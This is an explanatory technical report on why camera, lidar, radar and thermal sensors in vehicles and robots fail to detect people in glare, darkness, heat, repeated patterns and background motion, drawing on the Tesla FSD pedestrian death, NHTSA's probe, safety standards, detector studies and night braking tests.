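# Human-detection failures in robots and vehicles caused by lighting, sensor temperature, repeated patterns and background motion

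## How machines detect people, and what counts as a failure

Robots, farm machines and cars increasingly carry sensors that detect people so the machine can stop before it hits them. The sensors include ordinary cameras, radar, heat-sensing cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. All of them can miss a person in plain view even when no part is broken. The causes are often ordinary conditions such as darkness, glare, a sensor that is too hot or too cold, a repeating pattern like a brick wall, or movement behind the person.

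In November 2023, low sun blinded drivers on an Arizona highway, and some crashed. Johna Story, 71, got out of her car to help guide other drivers past the collision, and a Tesla Model Y struck her at high speed and killed her. The car was running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

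The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the following year. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the opening notice, listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which moved the case to a more intensive stage, raised the count to nine. The agency describes cameras that lose much of their performance in glare, and software that did not detect the loss or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In several of the crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated check for degraded vision might have affected three of the nine crashes.

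Neither NHTSA summary establishes whether the software detected Story, so her death is not a proven case of a missed person. It still shows the kind of failure this report covers, in which the sun is low, the cameras have no reported defect and the car keeps going.

### From the scene to the brakes

A machine detects a person from light, heat radiation or radio waves that travel from the person to a sensor. The sensor turns them into electrical signals and then into numbers. Software, or a simpler fixed calculation, turns the numbers into a statement such as "something is two metres away" or "pedestrian, thirty metres ahead, walking left". A controller applies a rule to that statement and cuts the power or applies the brakes.

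*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how automated vehicles detect objects. Sensors turn input from the surroundings into raw data, and perception software, typically using machine learning, condenses the data into a list of objects for the planning software. The list can be wrong about whether an object exists, about its state, such as its speed, or about its class, as when a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist. The planning software works from this list, so a person left off it will not cause the software to brake.

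Detecting a person too late can also be as bad as not detecting them at all. According to Subaru's manual *EyeSight* (2023), the company's stereo-camera braking system first warns the driver, then brakes automatically just before the collision if the driver does nothing. Subaru adds that the system may take some time to detect an object after it enters the camera's view, and that it cannot avoid a collision when the speed difference exceeds about 60 km/h. At that speed, a car covers more than eight metres in half a second.

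A factory sensor works in fewer steps. SICK's technical description *safeVisionary2* (2023) covers a safety camera that sends out pulses of infrared light and monitors a three-dimensional protective field. When an object enters the field, the camera changes the signal at its safety output, and the machine's controller must stop the dangerous movement. Pilz, another maker of safety equipment, quotes the standard's description of that output, which goes to the OFF state in response to a detection.

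### What each sensor measures

A single camera measures how much light reaches each pixel, usually in three colour bands. Software finds a person through differences in brightness and colour, and has very little information to use without them. The camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it from the person's apparent size or from where their feet meet the ground.

A stereo camera compares two images taken side by side. The same point on a person sits at slightly different positions in the two, and this shift, in pixels, is the disparity. Distance follows from

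*Z = f × B / d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing between the cameras and *d* the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 30 cm, a person 10 metres away produces a disparity of 30 pixels, and a person 50 metres away only 6. If the software measures one pixel too few, it places the nearer person at 10.3 metres, which hardly matters, and the farther one at 60. All of this assumes that the software has matched the same point in both images.

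Time-of-flight cameras and lidar emit light and time its return. The light travels out and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo from three metres away arrives after about 20 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. A time-of-flight camera lights the whole scene at once, while a lidar typically sweeps narrow beams across it. Both work in darkness, but sunlight can interfere with them because it contains the same infrared wavelengths as the pulses.

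Radar does the same with radio waves. It measures distance from the delay of the echo, and direction by comparing the echo at several antennas. The Doppler shift, a change in the echo's frequency, gives the object's speed towards or away from the sensor. Radar works in darkness and in glare, but it produces a coarse picture, and a human body returns a much weaker echo than a car does.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it needs no lamp or daylight. In the common uncooled type, the radiation slightly heats each pixel and changes its electrical resistance. A person shows up when their skin and clothing are warmer or cooler than the background. The camera's own warmth also affects the pixels, so the camera has to correct for it.

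### Recognising a person, or stopping for anything

Subaru's pre-collision braking system has to recognise what is in front of it. It identifies vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but Subaru says it does not identify dogs, deer, guardrails or trees. The company also warns that the system may not respond to small children, or to pedestrians who are sitting or lying down. This kind of system can fail because the image is poor or because it classifies a good image wrongly.

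The SICK camera does not distinguish people from other objects. Any object in the protective field triggers the signal, so a cardboard box stops the robot just as a worker's leg does. Makers specify such devices by what they reliably detect. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2020), the general standard for protective sensors on machines, defines the detection zone as the zone within which the device will detect a specified test piece, a standard object that stands in for a person or body part. The detection capability is the supplier's stated limit at which the device responds. In practice, this is the smallest or least visible test object that the device reliably detects.

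Stopping for everything is more cautious, but it only suits places where very little strays into the zone. A tractor that did so could hardly work in a field of waving maize. In SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024), the operating instructions for the same camera, the company restricts it to industrial sites with instructed adults, rules out outdoor use and notes that it does not detect transparent objects. Even indoors, some objects have to be in the zone, and the IEC standard allows an optional function called blanking, which lets an object stay there without stopping the machine.

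### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection occurs when the system fails to detect a person it should have detected. A false alarm occurs when the system reports a person or obstacle where there is none. Hoss and colleagues call these false negatives and false positives, and call the wrongly detected objects ghosts.

A failure to danger is a failure that leaves the machine running even though a person is in the detection zone. A missed detection does not always cause one, since a camera may miss someone in one image and detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later, before any harm occurs. A failure to danger can also happen when the sensor detects the person correctly but a jammed relay keeps the motor turning.

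Whether a failure is dangerous also depends on how the machine responds when detection stops. Subaru's system may pause when the cabin is very hot or very cold. A dashboard indicator then lights up, but the car keeps moving without automatic braking. If a sensor on a robot cell switches its output to OFF when it overheats, the robot stops, which leaves it in a safer state.

For a given sensor, reducing either missed people or false alarms usually increases the other. Suppose the software scores each patch of an image for how closely it resembles a person, and stops the machine when a score exceeds a threshold. Let background patches score 0 on average and people 2, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 misses 16% of people and raises a false alarm on 16% of background patches. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts the misses to 2% but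 raises a false alarm on half of all background patches. Any real product should do far better than this example.

If the light fades and people score only 1 on average, the software misses half of them with the threshold back at 1. The false alarm rate does not change, so the owner cannot tell from the machine's daily behaviour that anything is wrong.

Designers can also require a detection in several images in a row before the machine reacts, which removes brief glitches. But software that finds a person in 90% of single images finds them in three given images in a row only 73% of the time, if the errors are independent. The machine also reacts later. At ten images a second, a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres between the first image and the third. A better sensor, or a second sensor of another type, can reduce both errors at once, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

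Like missed detections, false alarms can put people at risk. A farm robot that analyses ten images a second for ten hours processes 360,000 of them. One false alarm per 10,000 images means 36 unnecessary stops a day, and a frustrated owner may well switch the detection function off, leaving people unprotected. On a road, a false alarm is itself a hazard because the driver behind does not expect a car to brake for nothing. Hoss and colleagues reviewed a draft of UL 4600, a voluntary US safety standard for autonomous products. The draft requires manufacturers to report at least the rates of missed detections and false alarms to support a claim that perception performs acceptably.

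### When nothing is broken

Engineers traditionally dealt with safety by asking what happens when a part breaks. This approach is called functional safety, and its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. It covers sensors that stop working because a wire has come loose or a chip has failed. Designers have good remedies for these faults, such as duplicate parts and built-in self-checks.

A camera facing the sun can fail to see a person yet still pass its self-check, because none of its components has malfunctioned. The car industry covers this kind of problem under the term safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" and explicitly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues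 (2021) explain that functional safety concerns malfunctioning components inside the vehicle, while SOTIF also concerns the limits of its sensors and its perception of the outside world. Their examples are ghost objects in radar data and cameras blinded by direct sunlight.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, explain the standard's two types of insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as a highway system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody included them. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a radar's restricted range. Specification insufficiencies are a particular problem for detecting people. Hoss and colleagues report the argument that nobody can fully specify what a perception system should do, because no finite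 description captures every appearance of a pedestrian. ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a complete specification. If the argument holds, perception testing is always incomplete, and testers have to choose which conditions to cover.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, and factory sensors have their own standards, with tests for temperature and interfering light, but the distinction also works for robots and tractors. In borderline cases, it can depend on what the maker promised. A camera that shuts down at 90°C has a performance limit if its maker promised operation at that temperature. If the maker promised operation only up to 60°C, someone has used the camera outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate.

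### Triggering conditions

A design weakness can exist for years without hurting anyone until it meets what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, something in the surroundings that exposes it. Conrad and Schildbach give the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. It works as intended on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the cars collide. The narrow field of view is the weakness, the slower car on the curve is the triggering condition, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether that behaviour causes harm depends on who or what is in the way.

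If NHTSA's concerns prove right, the Arizona crash has the same structure. The condition was low sun, the weakness was a camera-only system that lost performance in glare without detecting the loss, and the hazardous behaviour was continuing at speed without a timely warning. Both the glare and the weakness were needed to make the car dangerous. False alarms can also have triggering conditions. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

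Manufacturers already document several such conditions. Subaru warns of night, strong light from the front, and walls with stripes or bricks. Polestar's *Limitations for camera unit* warns that very high temperatures can switch the camera off temporarily. Industrial data sheets give numerical limits. Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor maker, rates one stereo device for ambient light above 20,000 lux and one time-of-flight device for more than 100,000 lux, roughly the level of direct summer sun. A simpler infrared sensor from Pepperl+Fuchs (2016) has a sunlight limit of 10,000 lux, and its reading shifts by 5 mm for every degree of temperature change. A 40-degree change would shift the reading by 20 cm, on a sensor with a range of two metres.

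Products vary a great deal, even among those that work with light. The table lists the tendencies that follow from what each type of sensor measures.

| Condition | Single camera | Stereo camera | Time-of-flight camera or lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | Strongly affected: contrast disappears | Strongly affected: too little detail to match | Darkness harmless; strong sun can swamp the pulses | Unaffected | Unaffected by light itself; sun-warmed surfaces can hide a person |
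| Hot or cold sensor | Affected: more image noise when hot; may shut down | Affected: also, the two cameras can shift out of alignment | Affected: measured distance can drift | Usually slightly affected: electronics drift | Strongly affected: the camera's own heat alters the signal |
| Repeated pattern | Slightly affected: a busy pattern can hide an outline | Strongly affected: wrong matches give false distances | Little affected | Little affected by painted patterns; rows of metal posts can add ghosts | Affected only if the pattern is also one of temperature |
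| Movement behind the person | Affected if the software relies on motion | Affected if the software relies on motion or merges nearby objects | Affected if moving objects enter the zone: false alarms | Affected: moving objects can mask a person's weak echo | Affected if the moving objects are warm |

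## Darkness, glare and low contrast

### Too few photons

Light reaches a camera in packets called photons. Some of the photons that hit a pixel during an exposure release electrons, and the camera measures their charge. In daylight a pixel collects thousands of electrons, so a few more or less make no difference. In the dark it may collect a dozen, so random variation of a few electrons greatly affects the image.

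Photons arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving stone. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average will vary by about 10 from one exposure to the next, because the standard deviation is the square root of the average. This variation is called shot noise, and no camera can avoid it because it comes from the light itself. The electronics add read noise, an error of typically a few electrons each time the camera reads out a pixel. The machine-vision trade body EMVA combines the two in its 2021 standard for measuring cameras. Apart from a small rounding term, the signal-to-noise ratio is

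*SNR = ηN / √(σ² + ηN)*

where *N* is the number of photons that hit the pixel, *η* the share of them that release an electron, and *σ* the read noise in electrons.

*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) gives a formula for converting light levels into photons, assuming a perfect lens and a middle-grey surface. For a camera with pixels 3 micrometres wide, an f/1.8 lens and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the formula gives about 2,300 photons per pixel at 500 lux, the light of a bright office. With *η* = 0.6 and *σ* = 3, the pixel collects 1,380 electrons and the signal-to-noise ratio is 37. At 5 lux, roughly the light on a quiet street with lamps, the pixel receives 23 photons and collects 14 electrons, and the ratio is 2.9. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that the lowest acceptable ratio is 10 and an excellent one is 40.

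A longer exposure collects more light, but people and vehicles move further during it. At 5 lux, an exposure of 100 milliseconds instead of 10 raises the ratio to about 11. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian crossing the road 20 metres away at 1.5 metres per second shifts by less than one pixel in 10 milliseconds and by 7.5 pixels in 100. The body is only about 25 pixels wide at that distance. If the car is also turning at 20 degrees per second, the longer exposure blurs the whole image by 35 pixels, and the pedestrian blends into the background.

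Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, recorded matching day and night images on a closed test track. At night they cut the frame rate from ten images a second to six so that exposures could be longer, and they drove at about 14 km/h to avoid blur. This is a sensible way to collect data, but the speed is lower than most drivers would accept on a road.

The camera can also raise its gain, which multiplies the signal after the pixel has collected it. This makes the image look brighter without adding information, because gain multiplies the noise by the same factor and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged (*Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography*, 2025).

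Automatic exposure makes poor light easy to overlook. In the robot-arm experiment reported in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), the light at the front camera fell 10.7-fold, but automatic exposure kept the average image brightness within about 3%, so a self-check based on image brightness alone would have passed.

### Contrast

To detect a person, the software needs both light and contrast, the difference in brightness or colour between the person and whatever is behind them. Someone wearing a white coat in front of a white wall may be hard to detect even in full sun, because their outline is faint in the camera image.

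The contrast needed to detect a person depends on the noise. Suppose a person is 10% darker than the wall behind them. In the 500-lux example, the difference is 138 electrons per pixel against noise of 37. At 5 lux it is 1.4 electrons against noise of almost 5, so one pixel is not enough to distinguish the person from the wall. Software can average over many pixels, and averaging 100 cuts independent noise tenfold. A nearby person covers thousands of pixels and a distant one perhaps a few dozen, so as the light dims, the software misses distant people first.

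The shape of the body matters too. An annex to the IEC's 2022 specification for stereo-camera safety devices works through the case of a plain grey sphere in a large hall with evenly spread ceiling lamps. The brightness of a point on the sphere is

*I(φ) = I₀ (1 + cos φ) / 2*

where *φ* is the angle between straight up and the direction in which that bit of surface faces. The top has the full brightness *I₀*, the sides have half, and the underside is dark.

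Contrast is lowest when the camera looks from the same direction as the light, here from the ceiling. From there the sphere appears as a disc whose rim is half as bright as its middle. The formula gives an average over the disc of 83% of *I₀*. The table compares the disc with four backgrounds.

| Background brightness (sphere's top = 100%) | Middle of the sphere | Rim of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
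| 100% (equal) | Same as background | Half as bright |
| 83% | 20% brighter | 40% darker |
| 50% (half) | Twice as bright | Same as background |
| 200% (double) | Half as bright | A quarter as bright |

The 83% background is the worst case because the sphere's bright middle and dark rim cancel out on average, so very little contrast remains once lens blur mixes them. A sphere on a floor in exactly the same grey paint is slightly easier to detect, because it is 17% darker than the floor on average and shows a dark ring. But the ring is thin, and blur wipes out much of it when the sphere is only five pixels across, a size the annex also considers.

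Only shading separates a grey object from a grey background, and it depends on light coming mainly from one side. Light arriving equally from every direction would remove the shading, although the annex notes that this does not happen in the real world. A person's colouring can also cancel some of the shading. The annex counts a sphere with sides 1.2 times lighter than its top, "like dark hair and white skin", among the worst cases.

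### Glare, backlight and sudden changes of light

Too much light also destroys information. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *EMVA 1288 Overview* compares a pixel to a bucket that holds a limited number of electrons. Once the bucket is full, the pixel is saturated, so extra light changes nothing and everything in that part of the image turns the same white. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio of a pixel's full capacity to its noise floor. A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has read noise of 3 electrons has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1.

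Outdoor scenes easily exceed that. A white van that reflects 80% of the light in 50,000 lux of sun is 16,000 times as bright as the dark trousers of a person standing in 50 lux under a bridge, if the trousers reflect 5%. An ordinary camera will either overexpose the van or underexpose the trousers. Some cameras combine a long and a short exposure to widen the range, but a moving person then appears in a slightly different place in each exposure.

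Backlighting is a common form of this problem. Automatic exposure adjusts to the bright sky or doorway behind a person, who then appears as a black shape. The outline may be sharp, but the face, the clothing and any limb in front of the body disappear. In *Design of Sensor Fusion Driver Assistance System for Active Pedestrian Safety* (2022), Kao, Yian and colleagues tested a webcam and a short-range lidar on a golf cart. In backlit scenes, the camera often gave the wrong distance to the pedestrian, and the system switched to the lidar.

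Lens flare occurs when the sun shines into the lens and some of its light scatters between the glass surfaces and spreads across the image. Dirt on a windscreen has a similar effect. Suppose a person produces 50 electrons per pixel and the background produces 100. The difference of 50 is about five times the shot noise. If flare adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel, the difference is still 50, but the shot noise rises to 33. Subtracting the average flare in software does not remove this added noise.

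Glare can also make detectors report people who are not there. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated disaster conditions to drone images from search-and-rescue datasets. On one dataset, the strongest simulated sun glint on water reduced the share of people found by Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, from 88% to 63% and raised its false alarms from 33 to 655.

When a vehicle leaves a tunnel, its camera's automatic exposure lags behind the change in light, because it reacts to images already taken and designers slow it down to prevent flicker. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) simulated a vehicle on a construction site driving out through a bright portal. At the worst moment, 35% of the camera's pixels were saturated, and the exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later, after the exit. A car at 50 km/h covers more than five metres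 in that time. The simulation contained no people, so it measured how long the camera was impaired but not whether a detector would have missed anyone.

The simulated camera adjusted with a time constant of half a second. If the light becomes 100 times brighter and the camera corrects exponentially in photographic stops (one stop is a factor of two), the image is still about five times too bright after half a second.

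The edge of a hard shadow often has more contrast than the edge of a person, and software that compares each image with a stored picture of the empty scene can mistake a moving shadow for an object. A person who steps from sun into shade can go from well exposed to nearly black in one stride. The IEC specification lists shadows and changing illumination among the influences that designers of stereo safety cameras must limit.

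Lamps that look steady to the eye can flicker enough to leave a camera's image dark. On 50 Hz mains power, many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second, and some LEDs switch fully off in between. If an LED is on for 2 of every 10 milliseconds, a 1 millisecond exposure misses its light completely 70% of the time. An exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds always captures the full 2 milliseconds of light, but it may saturate the image in strong light.

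### Lidar, time-of-flight cameras and radar

Sunlight, not darkness, is the main difficulty for lidar and time-of-flight cameras. A filter in front of the sensor can block only some of the sun's infrared photons, and the rest add shot noise. Suppose a returning pulse releases 100 electrons in the sensor and the electronic noise is 5 electrons. In darkness, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 9. If sunlight adds 10,000 electrons during the measurement, the ratio falls to about 1, and the echo can't be distinguished from a random fluctuation. Strong sunlight can also saturate the pixel.

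A time-of-flight camera is affected more than a lidar of the same power because it spreads its light over the whole scene. Brighter pulses would help both, but eye safety limits their brightness.

Dark clothing shortens the sensor's range. When a surface is wider than the beam, the returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity (the share of light it reflects) and falls with the square of the distance. A jacket that reflects 5% returns as much light from 10 metres as a white one that reflects 80% does from 40 metres. The relevant reflectivity is at the sensor's infrared wavelength. Some fabrics that look black reflect infrared quite well, so nobody can judge the risk reliably by looking at the person.

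Ordinary daylight need not be a problem for a good lidar. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared how many laser points four roadside lidar set-ups placed on the same kinds of cars by day and by night, and the typical difference was under 4%. The comparison covers only unobstructed cars under controlled conditions, and a car is a much larger target than a person in a dark coat.

Darkness, glare and low visual contrast do not affect car radar, which uses waves about four millimetres long, thousands of times longer than those of visible light. Sunlight contains almost no energy at that length. In night scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.134 for a camera-only system and 0.435 for a system with camera and radar. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The two systems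 use different software, so radar may not account for the whole gap, and the figures are not specific to pedestrians.

### How well learned detectors find people in poor light

Most current camera systems find people with neural networks trained on labelled images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how three of these networks degrade as the light falls. They darkened 862 drone images containing 1,097 people, added realistic noise, and kept each detector's threshold fixed, as an operator in the field would. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of people it found.

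| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| 33% | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| 13% | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 4.5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare the darkest level to dim dusk, so none of these images shows real darkness. A score that covers every possible threshold also fell to almost zero, so the fixed threshold does not explain the collapse. They then tested YOLOv11 on 300 real night images taken by drones over cities, and it found 2 of 759 people. They had trained it on rescue scenes, which differ from city scenes, and they ran no daytime comparison, so darkness is only part of the explanation. They also point out that an operator cannot tell a frame in which the detector missed everyone from a frame with nobody in it.

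Results from the road vary widely. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues, 2026) tested an off-the-shelf YOLOv11 on images recorded while driving at night in Helsinki and Espoo. The detector found 15% of the 1,173 hand-labelled pedestrians. Its log-average miss rate was 81.5%. This is the share of people missed, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

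*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports night-time log-average miss rates of 19% for a YOLO detector and 20% for another detector, Pedestron, on EuroCity Persons, a large set of street images from European cities. Neither detector had yet been trained on night images.

Darkness alone cannot explain a fourfold difference on the same kind of score. Bouzoulas and colleagues say that many of the pedestrians in their images were far from the car, and some appeared tiny. A claim that a detector "works at night" therefore means little without the pedestrians' distances and the light level.

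### Lost information or missing training examples

A detector can miss a person in the dark because the image contains too little information, or because the image contains enough information but looks unlike anything in the training data. More training can fix only the second problem.

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating them. They took 500 well-lit people from AODRaw, a set of unprocessed camera images, and reduced the light in steps while reproducing the sensor's noise. Then they ran the same detector on two versions of each image, one left dark and one with the gain raised to restore the original brightness. Both versions have lost the same photons. The scores are again average precision, but in a strict form that also requires tightly placed boxes, so even the well-lit score is only 0.30.

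| Average electrons per pixel on the person | Image left dark | Gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

In the 5-lux example above, the pixel collected fourteen electrons. At that level, the detector loses 0.20 points on the dark image, and raising the gain recovers 0.16 of them. Gain brightens the image but adds no information, so about four fifths of the loss came from the image looking unfamiliar to the detector, and at most a fifth from missing information. At three electrons, missing information may account for a third of the loss.

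This also affects how to interpret the zero recall in the drone study, where the darkened images stayed dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not establish whether brightness or noise causes the collapse, but the results from Pais and colleagues suggest that brightness accounts for much of it. Two of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's own findings support this. On their other dataset, with a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN found 45% of people in the same images where RT-DETR found none. And after they trained the detectors on moderately darkened images, recall at the darkest level rose from zero to between 6% and 19%.

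Improving detection through training is harder on real night images. George and colleagues cut Pedestron's miss rate from 20% to 14% and YOLO's from 19% to 16% by training on real night images. Training on artificial night images, which they generated from daytime ones, cut the rates to 16% and 18% respectively. Bouzoulas and colleagues trained YOLOv11 on about 51,000 night images labelled by a thermal-camera detector, and recall rose only from 15% to 21%. In the drone study, the extra training raised the number of people detected in real night images from 2 to 4, out of 759.

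Training seems to help most when people are already fairly visible. It helps little when they are both dim and small, and their size may be a bigger obstacle than the dim light. On the real images in AODRaw, Pais and colleagues found roughly the same scores in dim and bright light, but the score was 0.11 for the smallest people and at least 0.36 for everyone larger.

### Brighter images, infrared lamps and thermal cameras

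Image enhancement, which brightens the image and suppresses noise before the detector runs, is the cheapest remedy because it needs only software. Wang and colleagues tested six enhancement methods for detecting cars in their night images. Only one helped an off-the-shelf detector, raising its average precision from 0.316 to 0.363. The other five lowered it, one of them by half.

The same method raised the score of a second detector, trained on daytime images of the track, from 0.166 to 0.550. The gain is large, but the enhancement software had also been trained on matching day and night images of that track. On nuScenes, which has other roads and cameras, the method raised the camera-only system's score from 0.134 to only 0.148. Enhancement seems to work by making the image look familiar to the detector, and darker images contain less information for it to use. In *3L-D* (2026), a dataset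 with five graded night levels, enhancement and denoising methods perform clearly worse as the levels get darker.

An infrared lamp adds light to the scene without dazzling anyone. Its range is limited because the light reaching a person falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. The lamp on the wildlife camera in *ShadowWolf* (2025) reaches 15 metres, which is ample for a slow robot. A car at 50 km/h would need a stronger lamp, because it takes about 19 metres to stop, assuming half a second of delay and hard braking.

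In darkness, adding an infrared camera or lidar usually gives better results than enhancing the image, according to *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025). The best thermal-camera detector that Bouzoulas and colleagues trained found 75% of the labelled objects in a public set of thermal driving images, while the off-the-shelf colour-camera detector found 15% in their test on Finnish roads. The test sets differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

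Glass blocks the long infrared waves that thermal cameras measure, so Bouzoulas and colleagues could not put theirs behind the windscreen and mounted it on the car's roof, exposed to the weather. Thermal cameras can also fail to detect a person who is about as warm as the road behind them.

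## Pedestrian braking tests at night and crashes in poor visibility

Braking tests measure the whole chain from sensor to brakes, whereas a detector's score on recorded images doesn't show whether the car will stop. In these tests, a driver approaches a dummy on a closed track without touching the brake, to check whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops the car in time. AEB applies the brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision.

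The dummy stands on a low platform that a belt pulls along the ground. A computer times the movement so that, if the car doesn't brake, a chosen point on its front will hit the dummy. At 50% overlap that point is the middle of the front, and at 25% it is a quarter of the car's width in from the side the dummy came from. The dummy's legs swing, and its makers design the covering to give cameras and radar roughly the signal a person would.

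### Speeds, lamps and sun in three sets of rules

FMVSS 127 is a 2024 US federal regulation that carmakers do not have to meet yet. Euro NCAP is a European consumer programme that awards stars, so a car can do badly in its tests and still go on sale. UN Regulation 152 is the technical rule that cars must meet for approval in the EU and many other countries. *Information zu neuen Fahrzeugsystemen zur Erhöhung der Verkehrssicherheit*, a guide from ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, explains that EU law requires pedestrian AEB in cars and vans. The function must be on whenever the car starts, and turning it off must take the driver several steps.

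The table compares the pedestrian tests. The Euro NCAP column describes the protocol for 2023 to 2025, which the programme reorganised for 2026.

| | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP (2023–2025) | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed, pedestrian crossing | 10–60 km/h; 10–50 km/h for a child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–60 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Car's speed, pedestrian in the lane ahead | 10–55 km/h if standing, 10–65 km/h if walking | 20–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for warning | No test |
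| Dummy's speed when moving | 5 km/h walking, 8 km/h running | 5 km/h walking, 8 km/h running | 5 km/h |
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux |
| Darkness | At most 0.2 lux | Yes | No test |
| Headlamps in the dark | Low beam and high beam, in separate tests | Low beam for crossing, high beam for walking along | – |
| Street lighting in the dark | None | On for crossing, off for walking along | – |
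| Sun | Not within 25° of the car's line of travel when lower than 15° | No driving towards or away from direct sun | No driving towards or away from a low sun |
| Result required | No contact | Points for avoiding the dummy or slowing enough | No contact at lower speeds, a reduced impact speed at higher ones |

In the faster tests, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming half a second of delay and hard braking, so it has to detect the dummy at least 1.5 seconds before the collision. In that time a dummy walking at 5 km/h covers 2.1 metres. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the overlap is 50%, the dummy is still 1.2 metres outside the car's path when the car has to detect it. The car must therefore brake for someone who might still stop at the kerb. If the system waits until the person is in the lane, the car will hit them, but braking for everyone near a kerb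 will produce constant false alarms.

The test with a child behind parked cars is even harder. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, and the child covers 1.9 metres in that time. If the parked cars are a metre from the car's path, the child is only just emerging when the software has to react.

None of the three sets of rules tests a car driving into low sun, and UN Regulation 152 applies its performance figures only when nothing is blinding the sensors. The rules leave out glare because the sun moves and clouds pass, so two laboratories would struggle to get the same result. But a car could pass every test in the table and still have the weakness in glare that NHTSA suspects in the Tesla that struck Johna Story.

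The rules also treat darkness very differently. FMVSS 127 limits ambient light in its night tests to about that of a full moon, so the car has to rely on its own lamps. Euro NCAP lights its night crossing tests with street lamps, which makes them more like a town street. The UN rule forbids the system from switching itself off at night but includes no night test of whether it stops for pedestrians. Even FMVSS 127 runs its child scenario, and the one with an adult running from the left, only in daylight.

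Consumer groups began testing at night before regulators required it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its first night ratings in August 2022. More than half of the 23 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit. Fortune (2022) reported that the braking systems are less likely to work in the dark.

### Cars that stop for dark clothes and not for reflective ones

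In October 2026, ADAC published a test of six cars in the dark: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Hesse (2026) gives the fullest account in *ADAC-Studie*. ADAC based the runs on Euro NCAP's night tests but changed the dummy's clothes.

| Dummy and clothing | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary warning vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
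| Adult, standard reflective workwear | Almost all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child, dark clothing | All six detected the child |
| Child, reflective clothing and school satchel | Almost all failed; the Mercedes CLA stopped in time |

The Mercedes was the only car that detected the child in reflective clothing running out from behind a parked car. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) also reports that it alone stopped in time for that child. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) reports that the Mercedes reacted properly in every case. Hesse names the Mercedes only for the test with the child, so its result with the adult in workwear is less certain.

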